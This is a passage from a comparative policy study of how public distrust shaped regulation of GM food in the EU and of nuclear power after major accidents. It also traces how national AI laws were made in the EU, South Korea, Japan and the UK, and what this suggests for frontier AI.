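Studies that go beyond Europe put less weight on domestic opinion. Guillaume Gruère, Colin Carter and Hossein Farzin (2009) found that trade ties with the EU and Japan, which both require labels, played a part in countries' choice of labelling rules. A country that exports food to Europe may adopt strict rules because Europeans distrust GM food, whatever its own citizens think. Mauro Vigani and Alessandro Olper (2013) scored how restrictive GM rules were in several dozen countries and found that the structure of the media market helped to explain the scores. This is indirect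 evidence that opinion matters, since what people read and watch can shape their views. Neither study has a good measure of distrust for every country, because pollsters had asked comparable questions in only some of them.

### BSE, retailers, farmers and institutions

BSE is the usual explanation for why Europe and the US diverged, since European regulators had just failed badly and American ones had not. In *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, Gaskell, Stares and colleagues (2010) attributed a 1990s crisis of confidence in technology and regulation to BSE and contaminated blood, among other things, and thought it had passed by 2010. But support for GM food was at its lowest that year, so if BSE caused the distrust of GM food, that distrust persisted after the wider crisis had passed.

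Differences between countries don't fit the BSE explanation either. Britain had by far the most BSE, yet its government voted for GM authorisations at least 80% of the time, whereas Austria had only a handful of infected cattle and always voted against them. BSE may explain why European shoppers and newspapers were ready to believe the worst in 1996, but it poorly predicts which governments acted on those fears.

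A general European fear of technology is an even weaker explanation. Pincock reports in *More Europeans back biotech* that the 2005 survey found growing enthusiasm for medical and industrial biotechnology alongside continued opposition to GM farming. David Vogel showed in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American health and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones until about 1990, when the pattern began to reverse. A lasting difference in national temperament couldn't have produced that reversal, which Vogel attributes to public pressure, the views of the officials in charge, and how much scientific certainty each side's law required before regulators could act.

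Retailers are a better explanation, because they turned distrust into pressure without waiting for an election. A shopper who mildly dislikes GM food can easily avoid it by changing supermarket. A chain that loses even a few customers has reason to drop GM ingredients if it can find substitutes, as chains could in 1999. Once the big chains had committed to dropping them, food manufacturers had to follow, and farmers had less reason to plant GM crops. The companies that might have lobbied against strict labelling had already stopped using the ingredients. After 2004, the label kept GM products off the shelves because no chain wanted to be the one selling them.

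Thomas Bernauer's *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003) builds this into a wider account, in which European campaigners used public outrage to turn retailers and food makers, which had brands to protect, against the biotechnology companies, which sold to farmers. American campaigners faced a calmer public and a united industry. Paulette Kurzer and Alice Cooper (2007) similarly stressed the role of consumer activists and the opportunities that EU institutions gave them.

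American buyers could do the same. Around 2000, after McDonald's and other large buyers told their suppliers they didn't want GM potatoes, Monsanto stopped selling them. But American soybeans and maize go mostly into animal feed, oil and syrup, which shoppers don't see as GM products, so those crops never faced the same pressure.

European farmers' interests explain the limits of the rules. Hardly any of these farmers grew GM crops in 1998, so a ban cost them little, and organic farmers gained from it. But livestock farmers depended on imported soya. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, estimates that the EU consumed the protein equivalent of 36 million tonnes of soybeans in 2014, about 97% of it imported, and notes that more than 90% of soybean plantings in the three largest exporters were GM varieties. The EU kept importing the feed, with the Commission's authorisation, and exempted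 the resulting meat and milk from labelling. Europeans who distrusted GM food therefore got strict rules only where few producers needed GM crops.

The EU's institutions determined how long all this lasted. Under European law nobody may sell a GM crop until the EU approves it, so a deadlock between governments keeps it off the market unless the Commission steps in. American regulators treated GM food like other food by default, so a deadlock in Congress left it on sale. The same level of public unease could therefore block GM crops in the EU without having any effect in the US.

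### Loosening the rules in 2026

In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, which can change a plant's own genes without adding foreign ones. The EU reversed much of that in June 2026 with a law on plants from "new genomic techniques". According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as ordinary plants once regulators verify that they qualify. All other plants made with these techniques stay under the GM rules. The law starts to apply two years after it enters into force.

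Inf'OGM, a French site that opposes the law, reports in *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026) that plants in the new lighter category need no risk assessment and no label except on seed, and that governments can't ban them. It reports that 18 of the 27 member states voted for the text in April 2026, representing 66.59% of the population, just over the 65% threshold. France had long held out before changing its position. Without France, which has about 15% of the EU's people, the share would have been about 51%. Any country that voted for the law and has more than about seven million people could have stopped it by abstaining.

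Smart and colleagues had predicted that voting positions on GM crops were unlikely to change much, but several countries voted differently on the new law. Greece, Cyprus, Lithuania and Luxembourg, which had each voted against GM authorisations at least 80% of the time, voted for it. Romania, which had usually supported authorisations, voted against it. Austria and Hungary stayed opposed. The changes aren't quite reversals, because the plants are different this time, but they show that a country's record on one technology is an unreliable guide to its vote on the next.

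Public demand had little to do with passing the law. Its supporters talked about drought, pesticides and competitiveness. European Biotechnology quotes the Danish presidency of the Council calling the deal "a major step in strengthening the competitiveness" of European farming and food. Thirty agricultural and food industry organisations welcomed it, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Opponents did appeal to the public's views and interests, but the law passed over their objections. In the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Croatia said lawmakers should take account of public opinion, and Austria, Hungary and Slovakia objected that consumers couldn't make an informed choice without labels.

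Distrust did influence which plants the law excludes from its lighter category. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide can't enter it, however small the genetic change. Most of the GM crops that Europeans came to dislike in the 1990s had one or both of these traits. The plants that benefit most from the law are closer to what people had said they could accept. Ichim reports that in the 2010 Eurobarometer, 55% supported apples with genes added only from the same or closely related species, while 33% supported apples with genes from other sources.

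Ichim argued in 2020 that a more favourable public should make reform easier, but the surveys are too inconsistent to show that opinion had shifted that way. The public had probably become less interested, with BSE long past and few GM products in the shops, and that would have been enough for governments that wanted to act. If so, the law shows how far public interest has to fall before industry can undo a popular restriction. The reform came in 2026, 28 years after the halt began in 1998.

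### When distrust became law

Europeans' distrust of GM food led to binding rules when those rules cost important producers little and the law already required approval before sale. Where producers needed GM products, as with animal feed, equally strong distrust changed how ministers voted but did not lead to binding rules. In the US, the federal government acted only after a single state legislature forced it to, and by then food companies were organised well enough to write much of the federal response.

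Frontier AI does not currently meet most of these conditions. In most countries a company can release a model without anyone's approval, so companies remain free to release models when the legislature is divided. The companies that would bear the cost of restrictions are also large and already committed to the technology, like American soybean farmers in 2000 and unlike European ones in 1998. Public distrust could still act through buyers, as it did through supermarkets, because schools, hospitals and employers buy AI on behalf of people who might object to it. These buyers could drop a supplier after a scandal much faster than a legislature could pass a law, but only if a substitute is available that their users trust more.

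## Nuclear power

Nuclear power has had three large accidents, whereas GM food became unpopular in Europe without causing any. In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. News of each accident reached dozens of countries at once, so we can compare how different governments responded to the same accident.

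Some governments tightened the safety rules for reactors that kept running. Others passed phase-out laws that close existing plants by a certain date or ban new ones. In many countries, companies gave up on reactors because they cost too much, though people often wrongly attribute this to public opinion. Of these outcomes, stricter safety rules are the most similar to frontier AI laws, which mostly let companies keep releasing models under certain conditions.

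### Opinion and policy after Fukushima

A few weeks after the Fukushima accident, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries whether they favoured nuclear power and what they had thought before the accident. Average support fell from 57% to 49%. The table compares six countries.

| Country | Support before | Support after | What happened to nuclear power | Safety rules |
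|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 66% | 58% | Kept it | Upgrades at all plants |
| South Korea | 65% | 64% | Kept expanding | New independent regulator |
| Japan | 62% | 39% | Planned a phase-out, then dropped it | New regulator, much stricter rules |
| United States | 53% | 47% | Kept it | New rules on backup power and cooling |
| Germany | 34% | 26% | Closed eight reactors at once, the rest by 2023 | Safety review |
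| Italy | 28% | 24% | Voters stopped a plan to return to it | No plants running |

Support fell by eight points in both France and Germany, but only Germany left nuclear power. It fell by 23 points in Japan, which didn't leave. The level of support before the accident is a better guide to what each country did than the size of the fall, because Germany and Italy were the only two of these countries where most people already opposed nuclear power. Six countries are too few to prove this, and the "before" figures rely on people's memories, which fear after the accident may have distorted. But in *Same events, different trajectories*, Dei, Locatelli and colleagues similarly concluded from the histories of France, Britain, Germany and Italy that the political, economic and technical situation before each shock largely decided what the country did after it.

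The last column of the table varies much less. Every country with plants to regulate reviewed or tightened its rules, including South Korea, where opinion hardly moved, and China, which has no competitive elections. The Rising Powers Initiative credits protest with the new safety laws in Japan, South Korea and China, and protest probably helped. But regulators also learned from Fukushima that a plant can lose all its power for days, which would have given them reason to act even without protests.

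### Germany and Italy

Germany's first nuclear exit law followed a change of government, not an accident. The Greens entered the federal government for the first time in 1998, as junior partners of the Social Democrats. The coalition reached a deal with the power companies in 2000 and wrote it into law in 2002, 16 years after Chernobyl. The law banned new plants and limited existing reactors to about 32 years of operation.

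In late 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years, although more Germans opposed the extension than supported it. Merkel suspended the extension three days after the Fukushima disaster began. Two weeks later the Greens won enough votes to lead a state government for the first time, in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed since 1953. In June 2011 parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The reversal seems to have won Merkel's parties no new voters, but it probably kept some supporters from leaving.

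Germany was already moving away from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident, which sped up its exit. No company had begun building a reactor there since 1982, and Uekoetter (2012) describes the 2011 decision as "the final step in a long farewell". In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on nuclear policy in Western Europe, Müller, Thurner and Schulze argue that policy reversals came mainly from competition between the large established parties, which readily changed their positions when government office was at stake.

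In the 1978 Eurobarometer, Italians who thought nuclear power worthwhile outnumbered those who thought its risks unacceptable by 24 points. By 1987, after Chernobyl, opponents led by 46 points. That November, between 72% and 81% of voters chose to repeal each of three laws that supported nuclear power, including one on payments to towns that accepted a plant. Voters were not asked whether to close the existing plants, but the government had shut them all by 1990.

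Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law in 2009 to bring nuclear power back. Opponents collected signatures for another referendum, and the constitutional court allowed their question in January 2011, two months before Fukushima. In June, 94% voted against the government's plan. A referendum of this kind is valid only if more than half of eligible voters take part, and turnout was 55%. Low turnout had invalidated every one held between 1997 and 2009. Support for nuclear power was already low before the accident and fell by only about four points, so the accident seems to have affected the result mostly by raising turnout.

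### Sweden, France and Japan

Sweden's political parties agreed to hold a referendum on nuclear power soon after the Three Mile Island accident. The March 1980 ballot offered three options, all of which included an eventual end to nuclear power. The strictest, closing all reactors within ten years, got 38.7%. The other two, which together got 58%, allowed Sweden to finish the reactors it was building and run them before the phase-out. The number of working reactors therefore rose from six to twelve after the vote.

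Sweden's parliament set 2010 as the closing date for the country's reactors, but by then the government had forced only two to close. In June 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Owners closed four more between 2015 and 2020 because they were losing money. Only about two of the six closures can therefore be credited to the 1980 referendum, so the total overstates the public's influence.

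France had the largest anti-nuclear protests in Europe in the 1970s, and in 1978 slightly more French people thought the risks of nuclear power unacceptable than thought it worthwhile. The government still kept building plants. In 1981 President François Mitterrand's new government cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany, where local resistance had been persistent. It cut the national programme only slightly, mainly because it expected too much capacity. Nuclear power supplied 70% of French electricity by 1988.

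In Japan public opposition was stronger after Fukushima and came closer to changing policy. In an Asahi newspaper poll in June 2011, 74% wanted the country to phase out nuclear power gradually. In 2012 the government held public hearings on energy policy and a deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens read about the options and discussed them before answering. Support among participants for using no nuclear power by 2030 rose from 33% to 47%. That September the cabinet decided to phase out nuclear power by the end of the 2030s. Watanabe (2016) tries to explain this decision in *After the Fukushima Disaster*.

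The decision lasted three months. In December the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan during most of its nuclear expansion, won the election by a landslide, while an anti-nuclear party founded a few weeks earlier won 9 of the 480 seats. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*, a study of the consultation, concludes that the public had real influence but failed to turn it into votes. Takao adds that neither the meltdowns nor the shift in opinion changed the beliefs of the dominant pro-nuclear coalition.

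Japan restarted its first reactor under the new rules in August 2015, when opponents of restarts outnumbered supporters by about two to one. Only 14 of Japan's 54 pre-accident reactors were back in service by the end of 2025. Some could not meet the new earthquake standards at a reasonable cost, and others waited years for the consent of a governor or a court. Public opposition had more effect on how much nuclear power came back, and under what rules, than on whether it came back at all.

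### Kitschelt's argument

The best-known explanation for these differences comes from Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). Kitschelt compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany and argued that political institutions mattered more than the size of the opposition. He looked at how open a political system is to new demands, for example through parties, hearings and a strong parliament, and at how well the state can carry out its chosen policies.

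Kitschelt classed Sweden as open and effective at carrying out policy, the US as open but weak at it, France as closed and effective, and West Germany as closed but weak. Opponents could change official policy in Sweden, but in France they could neither change nor obstruct it. In the US and West Germany they could delay construction through local authorities and the courts, even while the national government still wanted reactors. They could usually win only delays in court, since no appeals court in either country had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

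France fits Kitschelt's argument well. Italy wasn't in his study, but its referendums are about as open a channel for public influence as a country can have. Germany is harder to fit, partly because scholars disagree about how open its political system is. Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, classed Germany as fairly open because of its federal system and strong courts, and the Netherlands as fairly closed. By 1988, however, the Netherlands had reached only 11% of the nuclear share it had planned in 1974, while Germany had reached 72% of its own.

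Institutions also change too slowly to explain the timing of these decisions. Germany had much the same constitution when it passed the exit law, extended the reactors' lives and cancelled the extension. Japan's institutions did not change between the phase-out decision in September 2012 and the election that ended it. Kitschelt's argument can help explain which countries gave protesters a chance, but who held office better explains when they won.

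In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb tested whether political openness was related to the fate of nuclear programs in 18 rich democracies before Chernobyl. Kolb measured the share of each country's planned reactors that never ran or closed early for reasons other than cost or technical failure, and scored openness from six features, including federalism, judicial review and the possibility of referendums. Across all 18 countries, openness had no significant correlation with the share of reactors stopped. Conflict among political elites had the strongest correlation, and public hostility to nuclear power also had a significant one.

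Institutional openness became significant when Kolb left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had not yet started using nuclear power. All four had fairly closed institutions, but giving up their plans cost them little. Governments that had already spent heavily on reactors defended them, and opponents needed access to institutions to obstruct them. The correlation with public opinion was weaker but still held among the remaining 14 countries. Kolb points out that disagreement among politicians may also make the public more hostile to nuclear power, so the effects are hard to separate with so few countries.

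According to Kriesi, federal systems with strong courts give challengers a chance to block policies but seldom give them new ones. This distinction matters more for AI than the classification of countries does. Opponents of nuclear power mostly wanted to block construction, whereas people who want safety rules for frontier AI usually need a new law. The American institutions that helped opponents stop reactors can therefore help AI companies stop those rules.

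### Opinion sometimes followed policy

*The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, by Koopmans and Duyvendak, presents data that challenge the assumption that opinion comes first. The opinion columns show the lead, in percentage points, of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable over people who found it worthwhile, so a negative number means supporters led. The last column compares nuclear power's share of electricity in 1988 with the share governments had planned in 1974.

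| Country | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Share of plan realised by 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 132% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 103% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 84% |
| Germany | 11 | 19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0% |

Public hostility does not appear to have stopped reactors. Countries with more opposition to nuclear power in 1978 tended, if anything, to carry out slightly more of their nuclear plans (a correlation of 0.28). Countries with more opposition in 1987 had carried out much less of theirs (−0.81). Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that people turned against nuclear power where opponents had already succeeded, and came to accept it where they saw no way of stopping it.

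Some of this evidence is weak. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990 because Switzerland was not in the Eurobarometer. Italy's 1987 opinion figure reflects Chernobyl, but the government closed its plants only afterwards, so opinion probably did change first there. Kolb objects that the 1974 plans were a poor baseline, since France and Belgium raised theirs after the oil crisis. Measured against later plans, those two countries built about as much as they intended, which still leaves them at the top of the table. Denmark supports the argument most clearly, because its parliament dropped nuclear power from its energy plans in 1985, a year before Chernobyl.

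If this pattern carries over to AI, polls may show less distrust after people have got used to AI everywhere than while they still think they can stop it. Comparing distrust with law would then partly measure how the law, or its absence, had affected distrust.

### Who makes use of an accident

Chernobyl frightened people throughout Western Europe, but it set off large protests in only a few countries. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, using reports from one national newspaper per country. Protest surged in Germany, where 80,000 people had demonstrated against a nuclear fuel plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria less than a month before the accident. Protest grew less in Switzerland and did not grow in the Netherlands.

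The Dutch case shows why protest can be a misleading measure of public influence. National elections were approaching, so the right-wing government quickly postponed its decision on two new reactors, and protesters lost their target. A researcher looking for a link between protest and policy would find a policy change without extra protest, and might conclude that the public had no influence.

*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) compares 12 established democracies in the two years after March 2011, using news agency reports, surveys, legislation and newspaper editorials. It suggests that an accident is more likely to change policy when protesters agree with the general public and have major political allies, and that protest is more likely where organisations and a policy dispute already exist. The researchers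 present these as hypotheses, and 12 cases are too few to establish them. But they fit Germany, which met all of these conditions in 2011, and Japan, where the protesters' allies lost power.

*The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative chapter on Western Europe, finds that neither a critical public nor sizeable protest is enough to produce anti-nuclear policy. *Comparative Phasing-Out Nuclear Energy*, an MZES project at the University of Mannheim, finds that public opinion was an important driver but that politicians had a great deal of freedom in the critical decisions.

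Franchino (2012), in *The social bases to nuclear energy policies in Europe*, used several decades of surveys to study how people revised their views after nuclear accidents. In most countries with nuclear plants, people seemed to weigh an accident against what they already knew, especially if they lived near a plant. This would explain why a distant accident changes opinion less where reactors have run for years without trouble. These findings support the link between accidents and public opinion, but they don't explain what governments then do, which depends on the factors above.

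Industry can also make use of an accident. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell immediately and permanently after Chernobyl, and that democracies accounted for most of the fall. They also found that US fossil fuel companies gave more to congressional campaigns after Chernobyl. Members who received this money voted against nuclear power more often after the accident, but not before it. Newspapers that depended more on fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power.

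The design compares the same members of Congress over time, so fixed differences between them can't explain the result. But the price of oil roughly halved in early 1986, which made new reactors less attractive around the time of the accident, and donors may give to politicians who are already changing their minds. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found a sharper slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Public fear of reactors seems to have had more effect where a rich industry also wanted fewer of them. It is hard to name an industry of that size that would gain from tight limits on frontier AI.

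### Stricter rules without a ban

The United States after the Three Mile Island accident is the best example of public alarm followed by safety regulation. In CBS News polls, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in April 1979, just after the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, issued no new operating licences for about a year. It then required emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant, better training for operators and changes to control rooms. In 1980 Congress raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000.

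Neither Congress nor the NRC shut down the nuclear industry. In September 1980, 59% of voters in Maine chose to keep the state's only nuclear plant running. In 1982, voters in three counties around Three Mile Island opposed restarting the undamaged reactor there by about two to one, but the vote was advisory and the reactor restarted in 1985. After Chernobyl in 1986, support for building more plants was down to 34%, but there was still no national ban.

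The NRC could act quickly because it already had expert staff and the power to refuse licences, and it needed no new law for most of what it did. Few countries have given any agency this kind of power over frontier AI, so after an accident of the same size, most governments would first need new legislation.

The new emergency planning rules gave local opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island a veto that Congress had never meant to give them. The plant was complete by the mid-1980s, at a cost of nearly $6 billion, but the county and state governments refused to take part in the planning that the rules required. In 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant, which had never run commercially.

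Cost, however, had stopped most American reactor projects before the accident at Three Mile Island. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly and borrowing became expensive. Utilities ordered only a handful of reactors a year from 1975 to 1978, when more than two-thirds of the public still approved of building more, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Worldwide, construction starts fell significantly after Chernobyl but not after Three Mile Island, and in some regions the effect of Chernobyl wore off after ten to thirty years. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) also treats Chernobyl as one factor among several.

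Opposition can itself raise costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that US states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. Opponents of nuclear power at the time paid much less attention to coal, so the difference suggests that local resistance caused some of the extra cost. But this is a correlation between states, and builders in those states may have faced other problems specific to reactors. More recently, two reactors in Georgia had plenty of political support, but Makarin and colleagues report that their estimated cost rose from $14 billion to $23 billion.

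### The return of nuclear power since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed up gas prices and made Europeans worry about energy supplies. The Robert Schuman Foundation attributes nuclear power's renewed credibility to the debate over the EU taxonomy, a list of investments that count as green, and to the new urgency of energy security. Public support for nuclear power rose in several countries at the same time, so the period can be used to test whether policy becomes more favorable when opinion does.

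Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors even though most Germans opposed the closure. In an August 2022 poll for the public broadcaster ARD, 41% wanted to run the reactors a few months longer than planned, another 41% wanted to use nuclear power in the long term, and 15% wanted to close them on schedule. The government, which included the Greens, delayed the closure by three and a half months, to 15 April 2023. That month, 59% of Germans said closing the reactors was wrong and 34% said it was right. Bertelsmann Foundation's *The Nuclear Option* calls the debate existential for the Greens, whose party grew out of the environmental movement. Friedrich Merz's party had wanted to keep the reactors, but the coalition agreement it signed in 2025 did not include a return to nuclear power. By then, the owners had begun dismantling the plants.

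Germans' demand for a nuclear exit faded as they got one, which is roughly what Wlezien's thermostat model predicts for public opinion. The price of gas could have caused the same change without any such mechanism.

Belgium went further towards reversing its nuclear phase-out. In 2003, a coalition that included two Green parties passed a law that banned new plants and required existing ones to close after 40 years. In March 2022, another government with Green ministers decided to keep two reactors running for ten more years. In May 2025, under a new coalition without the Greens, parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. The repeal allowed companies to build reactors or keep them running but did not require it, and two other reactors closed later that year because their owner, Engie, had no interest in running them longer.

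In 2023 Sweden's parliament changed the national target from fully renewable to fossil-free electricity, and that November it voted to lift the ten-reactor limit, effective at the start of 2024. About six in ten Swedes then supported new reactors. Public opinion and policy became more favorable to nuclear power over the same period, but parliament had already dropped the phase-out in 2010, well before the energy crisis.

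Japan's public opposed restarting nuclear reactors for a decade, but the government began restarting them before opinion changed. Asahi polls found 38% in favour of restarts and 47% against in February 2022, and 51% in favour and 42% against a year later, the first majority for restarts since the Fukushima accident. By then ten reactors had restarted, and the cabinet had decided to let old ones run for more than 60 years.

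Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025 and held a referendum that August on restarting it. About 74% of votes were in favor, but the measure failed because fewer than a quarter of eligible voters voted yes. In 2017, 58% of Swiss voters approved a ban on new plants, and in August 2025 the government asked parliament to lift it.

In the US, Gallup found that support for nuclear power rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, partly to supply electricity for AI data centres. Rising support accompanied looser safety regulation, which makes this the closest parallel in this period to the question about AI. But Trump wanted to cut regulation in general, and the AI industry needed power, so public support may not explain the order.

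In most of these countries, the war, the price of gas or the growth in demand for electricity changed the minds of voters and ministers at about the same time, so we can't say how much public opinion affected policy. The reversals show how long a restriction can last. Sweden took 30 years to drop its phase-out and Belgium took 22. Italy's government waited 22 years before trying to bring nuclear power back, and voters blocked the attempt after Fukushima.

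## How national AI laws were made or not made

No AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl had happened when governments wrote the first national AI laws. In most countries, there was no trigger event to strengthen the effect of public distrust on lawmakers. Officials often mentioned distrust, but usually as an obstacle to the use of AI rather than a reason to restrict it.

### The European Union

The AI Act began in July 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for president of the European Commission, promised to propose legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within 100 days of taking office. By that deadline the Commission had only a white paper ready, in which it acknowledged that people worried about AI and wrote that "lack of trust is a main factor holding back a broader uptake". On this reasoning, Europe needed rules partly so that more people would use AI.

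Europeans weren't especially hostile to AI in 2017. In a Eurobarometer survey that year, 61% had a positive view of robots and AI, and 88% said these technologies required careful management. The 88% figure suggests public support for some kind of rule, but gives little indication of how strict people wanted it to be.

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal relied on the EU's power to keep its single market working. If every member state wrote its own AI rules, companies would face 27 sets. That argument holds whether or not people trust AI, and it helps explain why the EU acted years before most other governments. The Commission's web page *AI Act* still gives the law's aims as addressing the risks of AI and putting Europe in a leading global role.

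The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, the part of the law that now matters most for frontier AI. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. ChatGPT was probably the main reason. In April 2023, the members of parliament leading the work on the Act promised rules for very powerful AI in response to an open letter from researchers and others calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They were reacting to a new product and to alarmed experts, although many of their voters were also worried by then.

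In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken this chapter by proposing that the developers of such models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were start-ups that hoped to compete with American developers. Italy had no company as prominent, and about a year and a half later its public was the most worried about AI of the nine EU publics Pew surveyed. If governments simply followed their publics on AI, Italy would have been the least likely of the three to back the proposal.

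The deal negotiators reached that December kept binding rules. All developers of general-purpose models must document their models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

Pressure to loosen the Act came mainly from companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying part of the Act in its digital omnibus package. Parliament approved the AI part by 423 votes to 57 in June 2026, with 174 abstentions. In its press release, *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament gives the purpose as supporting companies and preventing legal uncertainty. The Council gave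 final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. One official reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. Companies would have found it hard to comply without the remaining standards.

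The other reason for the delay was competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) points to official language about "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much, and calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they only gave the EU more time. People who want strict rules have the opposite complaint. Neither group could easily claim that the public had asked for a delay.

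Public anger is easier to see in an addition to the omnibus, a ban on AI tools that "undress" people in photographs or help to create child sexual abuse material. Sexualised images that users had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a scandal in January 2026. Parliament approved the ban less than six months later, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. Voters could easily picture what it covered, while few had heard of the rules that the omnibus delayed.

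The omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. But by October 2026 it had not asked for standards for these models, and instead pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice. In February 2025 the Commission had also given up its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to AI Policy Observatory's *all country summaries*. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

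Other countries drew on the AI Act. In Brazil, the president of the Senate set up a commission of jurists in 2022 to replace several earlier AI bills with a single draft. The jurists finished that December, days after ChatGPT came out, and the resulting bill draws heavily on the EU's approach. High public concern may have helped the bill through the Senate in 2024, but it can hardly explain why the jurists drafted it or what they put in it. Colombia's government also drew on the AI Act for its own bill in 2025.

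### South Korea and Japan

South Korean legislators started proposing AI bills in 2020. A committee merged several of them in early 2023, but civic groups objected to its principle of allowing AI products first and regulating them later, and the bill expired when the parliament's term ended in May 2024. The next parliament merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present voting in favour.

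South Korea's parliament passed its AI bill 23 days after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and 12 days after it impeached him. Probably few South Koreans were following the bill that month. Both main parties supported it, saying they wanted to make the country one of the world's leading AI powers while giving people enough confidence to use the technology. The near-unanimous vote on a bill that apparently drew little public attention looks like the quiet politics that Culpepper described.

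In August 2024, South Korean journalists and students exposed Telegram groups that shared fake, AI-generated sexual images of schoolgirls, teachers and soldiers. Parliament responded within about a month with a separate law that made it a crime to possess or view such images. The scandal may also have helped the framework act pass, but most of the act's content came from bills that were years old.

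The framework act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and must manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents, although officials expected few if any models to qualify at first. The largest fine is 30 million won, and the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. In a survey by the industry group Startup Alliance, 98% of AI start-ups said they weren't ready to comply.

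South Koreans were the least worried about AI of the 25 publics Pew surveyed, so public anger can explain hardly any of the weakness of the country's AI act, whether lawmakers were yielding to it or reacting against it. The act is binding but lenient, and industry mostly wanted it as a source of certainty and support.

Japan considered a stricter AI law than the one it passed. In February 2024 a project team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted a law that would have put duties on the developers of the largest models, with penalties for breaking them. A government panel later favored relying on existing laws and voluntary cooperation. The cabinet sent parliament a bill to promote AI in February 2025, and parliament passed it in May.

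The official summary of Japan's AI bill gave two reasons for it. Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many Japanese people felt anxious about the technology. Despite this anxiety, the law has no penalties for companies. It creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate.

The Commission had made much the same argument in 2020. Both governments thought anxiety slowed adoption, and each promised a law to reassure people. Only one of the laws allows fines, which are heavy. A minister's mention of public distrust when introducing a bill is therefore almost no guide to how strict the bill is.

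### The United Kingdom

In its 2024 election manifesto, the UK's Labour Party promised binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, and the new government said in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans, that it would seek to establish such legislation. The UK Parliament is among the easiest in the world for a government to pass a law through.

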